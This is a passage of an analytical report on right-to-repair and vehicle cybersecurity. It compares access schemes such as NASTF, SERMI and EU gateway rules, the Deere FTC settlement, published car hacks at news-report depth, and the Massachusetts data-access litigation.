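These motives do not make the arguments false. Anyone can check whether encryption protects a message from a program that is allowed to read the screen, and the answer is the same whether Apple or a rival raises the point. The claim that platform owners protect users better than outside developers would is harder to check, because it rests largely on the owners' own account of their incentives. A commercial motive is a good reason to ask for evidence for this claim, and to ask whether a less profitable safeguard would work as well. Carmakers could test that by letting an independent body authorise repairers, and Google could test it by putting Gemini through the same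 certification as its rivals.

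## The case for access with conditions

A middle position would give outsiders access on certain conditions. They would have to prove who they are, would get only the access the job needs, and would leave a record. Hospitals handle strong painkillers in much the same way, with a nurse signing for one patient's dose while the cabinet stays locked. Supporters of this position agree with campaigners that independent repairers need real access, including the ability to send commands, and with makers that giving this ability to anyone who asks would be dangerous. Who should run the checks remains in dispute.

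Suppose the computer that controls a car's engine fails and an independent garage installs a new one. The car will not start until a technician pairs the new computer with the anti-theft system, a step that would also help a thief. Three arrangements for cars handle this problem differently.

### The maker's own gateway

FCA Italy, a Fiat Chrysler company now owned by Stellantis, fitted its cars with secure gateways at the diagnostic port. *Der OBD-Port muss offen bleiben* (Macher et al., 2024), an article by lawyers who acted against the company, reports that mechanics had to unlock the gateway before they could clear fault codes, recalibrate parts or write other data to the car. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that FCA required garages to register, log in personally to a server and pay for a subscription. To pair the new engine computer, the technician would connect the diagnostic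 tool to the internet, log in, and start pairing once the server accepted the login.

FCA issued the logins, so it could cancel them. Because sessions ran through its server, it was also well placed to record who had connected to which car and to close a stolen account as soon as it learned of the theft. But a garage shut out by mistake would have to ask for its access back from a company whose dealers compete with it.

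### A register of vetted professionals

In the United States, technicians and locksmiths can get anti-theft codes through the National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a non-profit organisation. Under NASTF's *VSP Registry & Secure Data Release Model Terms and Conditions of Use* (2025), the technician applies by name, the business uploads its licences and NASTF arranges a criminal background check. NASTF charges $435 for a lead technician's two-year account, which the technician may not share with colleagues.

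On the day of the repair, the technician must be with the customer and the car, check the owner's driving licence and ownership papers, and confirm that the identification number on the papers matches the car. The carmaker then releases the code through its own website, sometimes for a further fee. The technician may use the code once, may not store it, and has up to five days to file a customer authorisation form with NASTF. Because the form can arrive after the car has left, it is more useful for investigating a theft than for preventing one.

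NASTF's registry manager can suspend an account, and does so without notice if the police or insurance investigators link a reported theft to it. The technician can appeal to a seven-member committee that includes repairers, carmakers, locksmiths and tool companies. The same committee hears appeals when a carmaker turns away someone on the register.

A stolen password should not be enough to get in, because the login also requires a code from the technician's phone. If a criminal still got in, NASTF would suspend the account after the theft report, locking out even an honest technician until the investigation ended. That is hard on the technician, but it limits the damage before anyone has to prove who was at fault.

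Technicians and locksmiths on the register made more than 471,000 transactions in a year, according to CollisionWeek's *NASTF Highlights SDRM Vetting as Programming-Tool Vehicle Theft Threats Evolve* (2026), so conditional access can evidently work on a large scale. The figure does not measure how many transactions were dishonest. To judge how well the vetting works, we would need NASTF to publish the number of thefts traced to its members.

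The register also does not cover anyone whose tool does not require it. Carmakers have long used it for their own diagnostic software, but independent toolmakers started using it only in 2024, as NASTF's *Scan Tool Security Validation Program* explains, and joining is voluntary. Technicians using a participating tool need a NASTF identity to add a key or work on the immobiliser, the device that stops an engine from starting without the right key.

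### Accreditation by outside bodies

The EU scheme for the same kind of information is called SERMI, short for security-related repair and maintenance information. According to Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Independent Operators (IOs)*, it covers keys, ignition, door locks and the car's control units, and replaces the separate certificates that each brand used to require. It started in August 2023 and is reaching EU countries gradually.

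Under the SERMI scheme, the garage applies to a conformity assessment body, an inspection company such as DEKRA that a national authority has accredited. The body approves the business and then authorises the technician individually. Digidentity, which runs the scheme's "trust centre", issues a digital certificate that the technician keeps in a PIN-protected phone app. According to Bureau Veritas' *SERMI Certification*, the garage has to check that the car is not stolen. The technician then uses the certificate to log in to the carmaker's portal and get the information for pairing the new unit. The carmaker runs the portal but does not decide who gets a certificate.

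The assessment body can reset a technician's certificate or revoke their authorisation through its own link to the system, without waiting for Digidentity's help desk, which keeps weekday office hours. Under Digidentity's *CAB Manual* (2026), a technician who loses a phone contacts the assessment body, which creates a new certificate for the replacement. Too many wrong PINs block the certificate on the old phone. The delay after a theft depends mostly on how soon the technician notices and calls.

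Each certificate belongs to one person, so the carmaker's portal can record which certificate made each request, while the assessment body knows who holds it. Digidentity's support staff work from identification numbers and treat an email that names a technician as a data breach. This separation keeps a technician's identity from people who do not need it, though an investigator may have to ask more than one organisation to reconstruct a single repair. The scheme also requires more paperwork before the first job than a carmaker's own gateway would.

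### Shutting out competitors

Whoever controls access can use it against competitors without refusing anyone outright, through high fees, slow approvals or a server that is often down. This worry is behind both the Massachusetts requirement that an unaffiliated body control access to car data and the dispute over who certifies AI assistants on Android.

FCA's gateway became the test case when ATU, a German garage chain, and Carglass, which repairs and replaces windscreens, sued the company in Cologne. The court there asked the European Court of Justice whether a carmaker could impose such conditions under Regulation 2018/858, the EU law on approving new vehicles. The regulation entitles independent repairers to "unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory access" to diagnostic information.

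The European Court of Justice (2023) ruled on 5 October that carmakers may impose only the conditions on access to vehicle data that are in the regulation itself, so FCA could not make garages register beforehand or connect their tools to its server. Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice Facilitates Access to Vehicle Data* (2023) explains that the ruling covers both reading and writing data.

FCA had argued that it needed the gateway for cybersecurity. UN Regulation No 155, which EU law refers to, requires carmakers to protect vehicles against cyberattacks, but it applies "without prejudice" to laws on who may have access to a vehicle's data. According to Igarr's *EU* (2025), the court concluded that a carmaker cannot rely on the regulation to add conditions of its own.

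The court was interpreting legislation and did not decide whether FCA's gateway made cars safer or whether FCA had set it up to hurt competitors. Under its reasoning, a gateway could be unlawful however well it prevented theft. Some people read the judgment as banning any security measure that made access even slightly harder for independents, according to *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways* by Noerr, a law firm that advises carmakers on how to respond.

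### Europe's new rules for gateways

The European Commission accepted that the law had left a gap, because carmakers had a duty to protect vehicles but faced legal constraints on doing so at the diagnostic port. The Commission had planned a separate law on vehicle data, but Brunamonti reports in *Access to OBD, turnaround from the Commission* that it chose to amend the existing regulation instead.

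*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (European Commission, 2026), in force since 23 June 2026, allows gateways but limits what carmakers may demand, depending on how much a repair changes the car.

| What the technician does | Whom the carmaker may ask to identify | Connection to the carmaker's server | What the carmaker may have the toolmaker record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads fault codes or the vehicle's identification number | Nobody | None | Nothing |
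| Uses other functions that leave the car unchanged | The tool and its manufacturer | Once, to get credentials | The vehicle and the tool |
| Resets service lights, tests parts or calibrates sensors | Also the garage | Once, except for some calibrations | Also each job, with the time |
| Reprograms software or pairs a replacement part | Also the employee | Throughout the job | Also the car's condition before and after |

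Pairing the engine computer is in the last row. The carmaker may limit the credential for that job to one car and 24 hours, so a stolen one would soon be useless. This is clearly better than a password that opens every car of a brand until someone cancels it.

The regulation also addresses the carmaker's conflict of interest as gatekeeper. For jobs that change the car, the carmaker may refuse a garage that lacks liability insurance or a legitimate business in the car trade, and for reprogramming it may also ask for proof of the employee's identity and job. It may not restrict independents more than its own dealers or charge for access through the port. The toolmaker holds the log and identifies the garage to the carmaker only by a pseudonym. The carmaker can see the details of a repair for set reasons, such as investigating tampering or a liability claim, and the toolmaker must tell the garage.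 Without these limits, the carmaker could use the log to see which customers had taken their cars to a rival.

If a carmaker suspects serious misuse, it can suspend a tool or have the toolmaker suspend a garage. It must notify the national approval authority, which has ten days to review the decision. Ten days without access could hurt a garage that specialises in one brand, and suspending a tool would affect every garage that uses it. The authority has to step in only if the suspension is "manifestly unjustified or disproportionate", which favours the carmaker in doubtful cases. In some cases a carmaker may keep its reasons for a security requirement confidential, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell a real precaution from an excuse.

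The rules give carmakers more freedom to set conditions on remote access than on access through the port. If dealers can diagnose or repair a car remotely, independents must be able to as well, but the carmaker may set any conditions that are necessary and proportionate for security. Noerr expects disputes over whether particular gateways comply with the rules. There has been little time for such disputes so far. Carmakers have until 23 December 2026 to start giving toolmakers the software or information for pairing parts on newer models, and until June 2028 for jobs that involve software updates.

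### The Deere settlement

In the US, the FTC and five states sued Deere in January 2025. They alleged that Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its machines and had reserved the full version for its dealers, so outsiders could not get it on any terms. Deere called the lawsuit baseless and settled on 8 July 2026 without admitting the allegations. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented when the FTC brought the case, welcomed the settlement as FTC chairman.

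The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to offer every owner and independent repairer repair tools equivalent to its dealers', on fair and reasonable terms. The tools must let them replace and reprogram control units, and disable or reset any lock, immobiliser or security function where a repair requires it. They must also include any AI-assisted search of the manuals. Deere must release future tools to them as soon as more than half of its US dealer locations have those tools. The order lasts ten years.

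The order has no separate exception for cybersecurity, so Deere cannot withhold a function just by calling it risky. Deere can still verify users' identities, because the order lists secure user authentication among the things it must provide. It may also require an independent repairer to have the owner's consent, as long as it does not make consent unreasonably hard to get.

Deere also does not have to act against any law, regulation or official guidance. The word "guidance" leaves some room for a security objection, since a regulator can warn against sharing a function without making a rule. The US car safety regulator did something similar in 2023 when it told carmakers not to follow the Massachusetts law. Another gap is that some Deere models use engines from an unnamed supplier, which must agree before outsiders get certain functions on those engines' control units. Deere has to make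 its best efforts to persuade the supplier.

Deere must let outsiders diagnose and reprogram machines offline by 31 December 2026, which matters on a farm with no phone signal. The EU rules allow carmakers to require a live connection for reprogramming. This lets a maker cut off a stolen tool partway through a job, but honest repairs then also depend on the maker's server. Deere must also serve any business or individual who "wishes to engage in" repairing its equipment, whereas NASTF can turn away an applicant with a criminal record.

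Earlier voluntary agreements between Deere and farm groups had few or no means of enforcement, and the promised tools were often missing, inferior or too expensive, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*. Under the new settlement, Deere must report regularly to the FTC and the states and justify any new function it keeps from outsiders. The FTC can ask the court to hold Deere in contempt. Nathan Proctor of U.S. PIRG called the settlement "much better" than the one farmers had reached in a class action. The order was awaiting a judge's approval in July, and Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. Nobody can yet tell whether the order will lead to more theft or tampering.

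### What the other two sides reply

Supporters of wider access mostly accept identity checks. AFCAR, an alliance of independent repair groups in Europe, backs cybersecurity but opposes gateways that obstruct legitimate repairers, Autopromotec reports. Supporters' stronger objection is that the checks extend to routine work. The new EU rules let carmakers require a garage to identify itself and show insurance before it resets a service light. Campaigners in the United States make the same complaint about gateways that affect oil changes.

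Conditions designed for professionals can also leave owners out. NASTF accepts only people who work in licensed businesses, so someone repairing the family car at home cannot join. The EU rules let carmakers restrict most jobs that change the vehicle to legitimate businesses in the car trade. Vetting can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Under NASTF's terms, a felony arrest may keep an applicant out even without a conviction, and someone who loses an appeal normally waits a year to reapply. A campaigner could reasonably say that a right to repair should belong to owners, as it does in the Deere order.

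Makers can reply, as carmakers did in Massachusetts, that an identity check does not secure a garage's computers. The EU partly addresses this by letting carmakers require toolmakers, but not garages, to meet recognised security standards. Makers can add that a log helps only after the damage is done, and that a garage's insurance pays accident victims but does not prevent accidents.

Carmakers already release the codes for starting a car to people whom NASTF has vetted, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that only the maker can decide whom to trust. The carmakers' argument about scale is stronger. A NASTF technician works on one car with its owner present, which limits the harm a corrupt or careless technician can do, while wireless commands can reach many cars at once. NASTF and SERMI designed their conditions for repairs on one car at a time, so their record is weak evidence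 that similar checks would be enough for wireless commands.

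## Where attacks on vehicles have come from

Most published attacks on cars went through systems that carmakers or their suppliers built for their own purposes, such as dealer websites and dashboard radios. No repair law had opened these systems. The main exception is the diagnostic port under the dashboard, which US law requires and which mechanics, researchers and thieves all use. Researchers carried out nearly all the published attacks and then reported them to the companies, so the record is better evidence of what was possible than of what criminals did.

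### Two university studies

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages over shared wires, mostly without checking who sent them. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), by a team led by Stefan Savage of UC San Diego and Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington, examined how an attacker could exploit this. Once connected to a car's internal network, the team could override its computers, for instance by applying or releasing individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that anyone who can reach a car's wiring can also cut its brake lines.

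The team, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, took up this objection in 2011 in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. They looked for ways into a moderately priced sedan without touching it. The maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of that model in the year the car was made. They got in through the CD player, the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls, the car's mobile phone connection and the device mechanics plug into the diagnostic port. Each route gave them complete control. They could track the car, listen to conversations inside it, or unlock and start it for an accomplice. To show how far one command could reach, they made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart chime at the same time. Nobody then knew of a criminal who had done anything similar.

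The attack through the mechanics' device is the most relevant to repair laws. Since 2004 the US Environmental Protection Agency has required new cars to support a common standard, so that diagnostic and reprogramming software can work with any such device. That rule resembles a repair mandate. Checkoway and colleagues found that the device did not check who was sending it commands, so an intruder on a workshop's wireless network could take it over. The device could then have infected every car it was used on, as well as other devices. Manufacturers would predict this result, since a required interface had enlarged the attack surface.

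The standard did not require anyone to leave out the check, however. Checkoway and colleagues wrote that authentication and encryption would have prevented the attack. The device was also the carmaker's standard tool for its dealers, so keeping repairs at dealerships would not have removed the weakness.

Repair tools also helped the researchers. They used the maker's device and programming software in their tests, extracted most components' software through the car's internal network, and replaced the parts they broke with spares bought online. Campaigners argue that researchers benefit from tools made for mechanics, and this is a documented example. A well-funded attacker could have bought the same equipment.

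Almost every flaw found in the 2011 study occurred where code from one company met code from another. Carmakers typically write a specification and buy the finished component, and Checkoway and colleagues learned that carmakers often have no access to the supplier's source code. A carmaker may therefore be unable to check its own car thoroughly, which weakens the claim that only the maker can keep it secure. A repair law would not help much either, since it gives mechanics tools and manuals rather than suppliers' code.

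### The Jeep recall

In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee through its radio and navigation unit, which had its own mobile connection. They wrote in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) that they wanted to answer the common criticism that an attacker would need to be physically close to the car.

The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, described a remote attack on a Jeep in *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). Attackers could disable the transmission and, at lower speeds, stop the engine or interfere with the brakes. They could also track the car's position and speed, but could steer it only in reverse.

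The researchers' report reached the car safety regulator on 20 July 2015 (NHTSA, 2015). Three days later, Fiat Chrysler announced the recall that carmakers have since cited against the Massachusetts law. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), 1,424,519 vehicles had the affected radios. A communications port had unintentionally been left open. Sprint, the mobile network, blocked access to the port, and Fiat Chrysler issued a software update that owners could install themselves or have a dealer install for free. An outside security review found further flaws, which the two companies also fixed.

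The fix supports arguments on both sides. Sprint's block could protect every car without a garage visit because two companies controlled the connection. But owners did not need a dealer to install the update, and campaigners want independent shops to be able to do this kind of patching.

The CERT Coordination Center advised carmakers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment, telematics and diagnostic connections, or at least to limit access carefully. Either measure would reduce the harm from any intruder, including one who entered through a legally required interface. Complete isolation is not realistic for the diagnostic port, because a mechanic has to reach the brake computer to repair it.

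### Company websites and servers

In June 2024 Sam Curry, who later found the Subaru flaw that Secure Repairs cites, and several colleagues reported flaws in a Kia dealer website. Curry describes in *Hacking Kia* a demonstration tool that needed only a car's number plate and took about 30 seconds. On most recent models the user could locate, unlock and start the car, and on some could look through its cameras. The tool also revealed the owner's name and contact details, and the owner was not notified.

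Curry estimated that the flaws affected almost any Kia made after 2013, but his list of models shows that an attacker could see only the location of many older cars and could do nothing with some of them. Kia told the researchers in August that it had fixed the problem and later confirmed that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

The website let people who were not dealers use dealers' powers. A law requiring Kia to admit independent garages would have added genuine accounts, but it would not have affected this flaw, because the attack did not need a genuine account.

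Curry and Shubham Shah found the Subaru flaw in November 2024. They couldn't get in through Subaru's customer app, whose authorisation checks Curry calls sound in *Hacking Subaru*, but they did get in through a website for Subaru's staff. There they could start, stop, lock or unlock any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see a year of its movements to within five metres. They reported the flaw shortly before midnight, and Subaru had fixed it by the following afternoon. Curry says nobody exploited it maliciously.

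Subaru had secured its public interface more carefully than its internal one, which gives some support to the view that companies secure the interfaces they expect outsiders to use. Curry was more worried about how much ordinary employees could see, saying that "the whole thing relies on trust". Carmakers have cited the principle of least privilege against independent garages, but Subaru's own system did not follow it.

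Another case became public in November 2026. Two researchers broke into the servers of two carmakers early that year and could unlock and start any of their connected cars across several regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*. The carmakers had left administrator credentials where users could see them, and both have since patched the flaws. A Croatian report, tportal's *Stručnjaci uspjeli daljinski otključati i pokrenuti automobile dvaju velikih proizvođača* (2026), adds that an intruder in another country could also locate a car.

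### Devices that other companies add

Outside companies have also introduced weaknesses. In July 2026, researchers at UC San Diego revealed a flaw in the KARR Security System, an anti-theft device that car dealers had installed in several brands. DeGeurin (2026), in *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, reports that someone within Bluetooth range could unlock the doors, or stop the car from starting if the engine was off. Cawley (2026) gives a slightly higher figure in *Experts warn 2.2 million cars could be at risk of hijacking*. KARR Security says it knows of no thefts that used the flaw.

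The company behind the device reportedly learned of the problem in January 2025 and released a patch on 20 July 2026, about 18 months later. Many drivers never paid for the device and may not know they have it, so they are unlikely to install the patch.

The slow response fits Apple's argument that outsiders have less incentive to protect users. But this outsider didn't need an access law, because it got in through the dealers, whose trade association opposes giving third parties access to wireless data.

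The plug-in devices that some insurers give drivers are another example. Foster and Koscher (2015) report in *Exploring Controller Area Networks* that Foster had studied such devices and found the security of some "often an afterthought, if existent at all". This finding supports Wiens's case for an official data channel, though such a channel might have flaws of its own.

### Thefts

In 2022 thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 from outside the London-area home of Ian Tabor, who runs the UK chapter of a car-hacking group. Someone had earlier pulled at its bumper and headlight. The Drive's *Shadetree hackers are stealing cars by injecting code into headlight wiring* explains that thieves connect to a car's internal network through the wiring behind the headlight, then unlock the car and drive it away.

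SlashGear's *This Headlight Hack Makes Toyotas Easy Pickings For Thieves* reports that thieves do not need to get into the cabin first. It also describes the RAV4 as the most popular SUV in the United States, so the number of exposed cars may be large, but nobody has published a count.

Ken Tindell, an engineer who examined the method with Tabor, said in Urgent Communications' *Cybercriminals ‘CAN’ steal your car, using novel IoT hack* that makers will have to rethink the security of their control networks. He said engineers usually think about wiring, reliability and cost.

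A repair law would neither open nor close this route of attack, but closing it could make repairs harder. The obvious way to stop an attacker's device from sending commands is to require each component to prove that it is genuine. A replacement part would then need the maker's approval before the car accepted it, a pairing step that independent garages already struggle with. Some of the locks that campaigners object to may therefore be responses to real thefts.

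Thieves also attack vehicles through the diagnostic port, using tools like those locksmiths use to program keys. The trade publication CollisionWeek reports that this threat is evolving, and NASTF vets technicians partly in response to it. A law that made key programming available to anyone would help thieves unless it also required identity checks.

| Case | Found by | Entry point | What an attacker could do | Vehicles exposed | Fix | Effect of a repair mandate |
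|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port and mechanics' device, 2010–11 | UC San Diego and University of Washington | Diagnostic port and the device that plugs into it | Control brakes, engine and other systems | Any car the device served | Researchers advised authentication and encryption | Helped create it: federal rules required the port and the device standard |
| Other routes in the 2011 study | Same team | CD player, Bluetooth, mobile connection | The same, plus eavesdropping, tracking and theft | 100,000–200,000 of that model built in the year | Team expected industry to fix many of the flaws soon | None |
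| Jeep, 2015 | Miller and Valasek | Mobile connection of the radio unit | Interfere with engine, transmission, brakes and, in reverse, steering | About 1.4 million | Network block and software update | None |
| RAV4 thefts, from 2022 | Tabor and Tindell | Wiring behind the headlight | Unlock and drive away | No count | Tindell wants redesigned control networks | None, but the remedy may hinder repairs |
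| Thefts by key programming | Trade bodies | Diagnostic port | Make a working key | No count | Vetting of technicians | Could make it worse without identity checks |
| Kia, 2024 | Curry and colleagues | Dealer website | Locate, unlock, start | Most Kias since 2013, to differing degrees | Kia repaired the site in about two months | None |
| Subaru, 2024, published 2025 | Curry and Shah | Staff website | Locate, unlock, start | All connected cars in three countries | Subaru repaired the site within a day | None |
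| KARR device, 2026 | UC San Diego | Bluetooth | Unlock, or prevent starting | At least 2 million | Patch after about 18 months | None |
| Two carmakers, 2026 | Two researchers | Company servers | Locate, unlock, start | All connected cars in several regions | Makers patched the servers | None |

### What the wider counts add

The table contains only well-known cases. Researchers at the Swedish universities of Gothenburg and Chalmers have found more than 400 flaws in recent cars, some of which could let an attacker interfere with steering or braking, according to Boháč's *Hackeři mohou převzít kontrolu nad autem, aniž by se ho dotkli*. McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, cites Swedish research that found more than a third of connected-car flaws in external apps, websites and cloud services. That category includes carmakers' own websites as well as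 other companies' apps, so the figure does not show how many of the flaws a repair law might affect. Counts of flaws also do not measure how often criminals use them.

Upstream Security, which sells monitoring services for connected vehicles, counts publicly reported incidents each year. In 2023 and 2024, the largest group involved the servers behind telematics and apps, which is consistent with the Kia and Subaru cases. But the count includes ransomware and data leaks at car businesses, which may not affect any vehicle, and the company has a commercial reason to present the threat as large.

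NHTSA, which has no product to sell, looked for real attacks after the Jeep demonstration. It reviewed 30 reports from drivers and the manufacturer about thefts or odd behaviour that owners blamed on hackers, and confirmed none of them. Twenty-six of the reports came in after a magazine had described the demonstration, which suggests that publicity prompted most of them.

### Why the record cannot settle the question

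The number of flaws found in carmakers' websites may partly reflect how easy websites are to test. Curry's team could test a carmaker's website from a laptop, while the 2011 team had to buy cars and spare components and wrote some of its own analysis software.

Successful criminals do not publish their methods, and their victims may not notice the attack. Kia and Subaru owners would have received no alert if someone had taken over their accounts. The statements that nobody exploited these flaws rest largely on checks by the companies themselves, which benefit from that conclusion. Owners notice car thefts more easily, but they usually cannot tell how the thief got in.

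Carmakers have not yet built the open platform that Massachusetts requires, so its absence from the table is not evidence that it would be safe. The most similar existing systems are the websites through which dealers and staff send commands to cars, and their security has failed repeatedly. These cases support both the campaigners' argument that carmakers' own security is too poor for them to lecture garages about it, and the carmakers' argument that a similar platform with many more users would probably fail too.

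They do count against the narrower claim that keeping outsiders out has kept cars secure. Kia and Subaru had not given independent garages access to these websites, yet a handful of outsiders took control of the sites. The cases also count against the idea that more mechanics would have caught these errors, since security researchers found all the software flaws in the table.

### What protected the researchers

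The Section 1201 ban on breaking digital locks could have exposed the early researchers to lawsuits. The statute had an exception for security testing, but many researchers considered it too narrow to rely on. In October 2015, three months after the Jeep demonstration, the Librarian of Congress adopted an exemption for good-faith security research, which took effect for cars a year later. The 2018 version dropped the list of eligible device types, and the current one lasts until October 2027.

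The security research exemption lets researchers bypass a lock on a device they acquired lawfully or have the owner's permission to test. They may do so only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in conditions designed to avoid harm to the public, and must use the results mainly to make such devices safer. Like the repair exemptions, it places no duty on makers.

The exemption would not have helped much with the Kia and Subaru findings. It applies to locks on copyrighted software, while the main legal risk in testing a company's server comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against entering computers without authorisation. The exemption offers no defence under that law. This also matters to researchers who test AI models on a company's servers. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security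 research, but the policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing.

Legal risk may have kept other researchers from looking for flaws or publishing them, which is another reason to treat the list of known flaws as incomplete. A repair law would not remove that risk for anyone testing a carmaker's servers, because it gives rights to people who own or repair the product. A researcher who owns a Subaru may take the car apart but needs Subaru's permission to test the website that can unlock it.

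## Whether an open platform for car data can be secure

No open platform exists to test yet, so the carmakers and the state of Massachusetts have argued about the security of one mostly in court. The carmakers sued within weeks of the November 2020 vote.

The dispute follows a national agreement on access to diagnostic information and tools, which two associations of carmakers and two from the parts and repair trade signed in January 2014. The repair side promised not to back any new state law until January 2019 at the latest. *Automotive Right to Repair in Maine*, a collection of documents compiled by the state legislators Collamore and Roberts, reprints the agreement. The agreement dealt mainly with tools that plug into the car, but by 2020 telematics had opened a second, wireless channel that a garage cannot plug into.

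### Why makers say the law forbids safeguards

The 2020 law requires access through the diagnostic port to be "standardized and not require any authorization" by the manufacturer (quoted in Bigelow and Wilson), unless a body unaffiliated with manufacturers runs a single authorization system for all makes. Cars with telematics must also have an "open access platform" for data and commands.

Carmakers argue that a car has to check who is sending it commands. The law allows this check only through the common, independent system, which nobody has set up. Until someone does, a maker that obeys the law must leave the check out. On appeal, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that the law "effectively bars manufacturers from implementing these controls at all", according to Bigelow (2026), in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*. The Alliance says that federal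 safety law prohibits cars without adequate protection, so a maker cannot obey both laws and the federal one must prevail, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption can also apply when a state law only obstructs what Congress wanted, and the Alliance argued that too.

The carmakers' argument is weakest where it relies on nobody having set up the system. Carmakers and repairers already share a register of vetted technicians at NASTF, so the trade can create a body to run the system when it wants one. But the Massachusetts law appointed nobody to create that body, barred carmakers from running the system, and required the platform from model year 2022. The carmakers therefore have a stronger complaint about the law's drafting and timing than about whether an open platform can ever be safe.

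It is also unclear how much the ban on authorisation covers. Encryption hides messages from eavesdroppers but doesn't control who may repair a car, so a maker could presumably keep it. Requiring every command to carry a digital signature from the maker's server looks more like authorisation. In October 2022, nearly two years into the case, the two sides were still filing briefs on what the law's wording meant. In its *Plaintiff's Brief Regarding Textual Interpretation of the Data Access Law* (2022), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the state's Attorney General had "refused to offer interpretations" on practical questions.

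### Switching telematics off

The platform duty applies only to cars that "utilize" a telematics system. The state's lawyers therefore argued that a maker could comply at once by disabling telematics in the cars it sells in Massachusetts. Subaru and Kia did so in model year 2022 cars, and the Massachusetts Attorney General (2022) relied on their example after the trial ended. The Alliance replied in its *Plaintiff's Supplemental Brief* (2022) that the two companies' decision "does not change the issues before this Court".

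Disabling telematics protects cars very well against remote attack. Researchers were later able to unlock and start customers' cars through Subaru's and Kia's websites, and a car with its telematics off would presumably have ignored those commands. But owners lose services such as automatic crash alerts, and independent garages gain no data. The garages are no longer at a disadvantage only because dealers lose the data too.

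According to Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Attorney General also said that makers could comply "within months" with a wireless dongle. This small device plugs into the diagnostic port and passes data to the owner or garage. If it has no mobile connection of its own, an attacker has to come close to the car. But similar devices have a poor security record, as the mechanics' device in the 2011 university study and some insurers' plug-in devices showed. A safe dongle would need to check who is sending commands. The owner could authorize the sender without the maker's permission, for example by approving the garage's tablet from a phone.

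The state argued that carmakers could comply with the law's diagnostic port requirement because some already gave standardised access. The trial evidence concentrated on General Motors and Fiat Chrysler, and the Massachusetts Attorney General (2021) maintained that it showed "multiple paths" to compliance for both companies. A design that complies with the law may still be a poor one, and the court did not have to choose the best design.

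### What changed between NHTSA's two letters

For more than two years, Massachusetts had promised the court not to enforce the law while the case was pending. In March 2023, Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced that the promise would end on 1 June. She wrote that the people of Massachusetts deserved "the benefit of the law they approved more than two years ago". The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Defendant's Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff's Emergency Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2023) repeated this line after the carmakers asked the judge to block enforcement.

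NHTSA, the car safety regulator, sent carmakers the first of its two letters on 13 June. Besides warning about attacks on several vehicles at once, it called crashes, injuries and deaths "foreseeable outcomes", as Bloomberg Law's *New US Agency Joins Fray Over Massachusetts Repair Law, Car Data* reported. NHTSA concluded that federal law overrode the state's. It also objected to disabling telematics, the state's quickest alternative to the open platform, because emergency services could lose crash alerts, investigators could lose data, and some makers could no longer fix recalled cars wirelessly.

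Ten weeks later NHTSA wrote to the state's lawyers, who had told the agency that a maker could comply by giving garages wireless access only from close to the car, for instance over Bluetooth. NHTSA said that such a design, carefully built, would "significantly reduce" the risk, and that federal law would not override the state's if makers complied that way. It accepted that the technology was not immediately available and that makers might need a reasonable time to develop and test it.

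NHTSA's view of the danger barely changed between the two letters, although some accounts treat the second as a reversal. In both, it worried about remote commands to many cars at once. The second letter differed in including the state's assurance that its law did not require long-range access. NHTSA also said it did not regard independent garages, or owners working on their own cars, as necessarily a greater cybersecurity concern than carmakers and dealers. Its position supports the campaigners' case for trusting independent repairers and the carmakers' concern about long-range access.

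Requiring an attacker to be near the car makes attacks more work. Someone who steals a garage's login for a long-range system may be able to reach every car that the login covers, but with a Bluetooth-only system the thief has to go to each car. Short range doesn't stop a car thief who is already beside the car, so the platform would still have to verify who is requesting access. Without that check, it could have the same problem as the KARR anti-theft device, which had a flaw that let anyone in Bluetooth range unlock the doors.

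A short-range platform also lacks much of what garages wanted. Chad Bechtel's plan to call customers as soon as a fault appears depends on seeing the fault while the car is elsewhere. A Bluetooth platform would give Bechtel little that the port does not, while the maker's dealers would keep their long-range alerts. The state told NHTSA in August 2023 that the platform could use "cellular, Wi-Fi, and Bluetooth", according to Seyfarth, but NHTSA's objection would still apply to a maker that let garages send commands over the mobile network.

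One compromise would be to make a car's data available remotely but accept commands only from beside the car. Garages could then spot faults early and order parts, and customers would have to bring the car in for the repair anyway. Wiens and colleagues report that fleet operators already monitor their trucks remotely this way. Engineers would have to ensure that the data channel could not carry commands, which is hard. The Jeep's radio, for example, gave outsiders control of the engine, though it was not meant to. Leaked data could still reveal things about the owner. This design would address NHTSA's stated worry better than an open command channel would, and give garages more than Bluetooth alone.

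### The ruling and the appeal

The case went to trial in June 2021 but was not decided for more than three years. Judge Denise Casper took it over in January 2025 and dismissed it on 11 February. According to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025), she found that the Alliance lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and that it "has not met its burden" of proving that the law obstructed Congress's purposes. Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* adds that she interpreted the statute's reach narrowly and saw no clear conflict with federal law.

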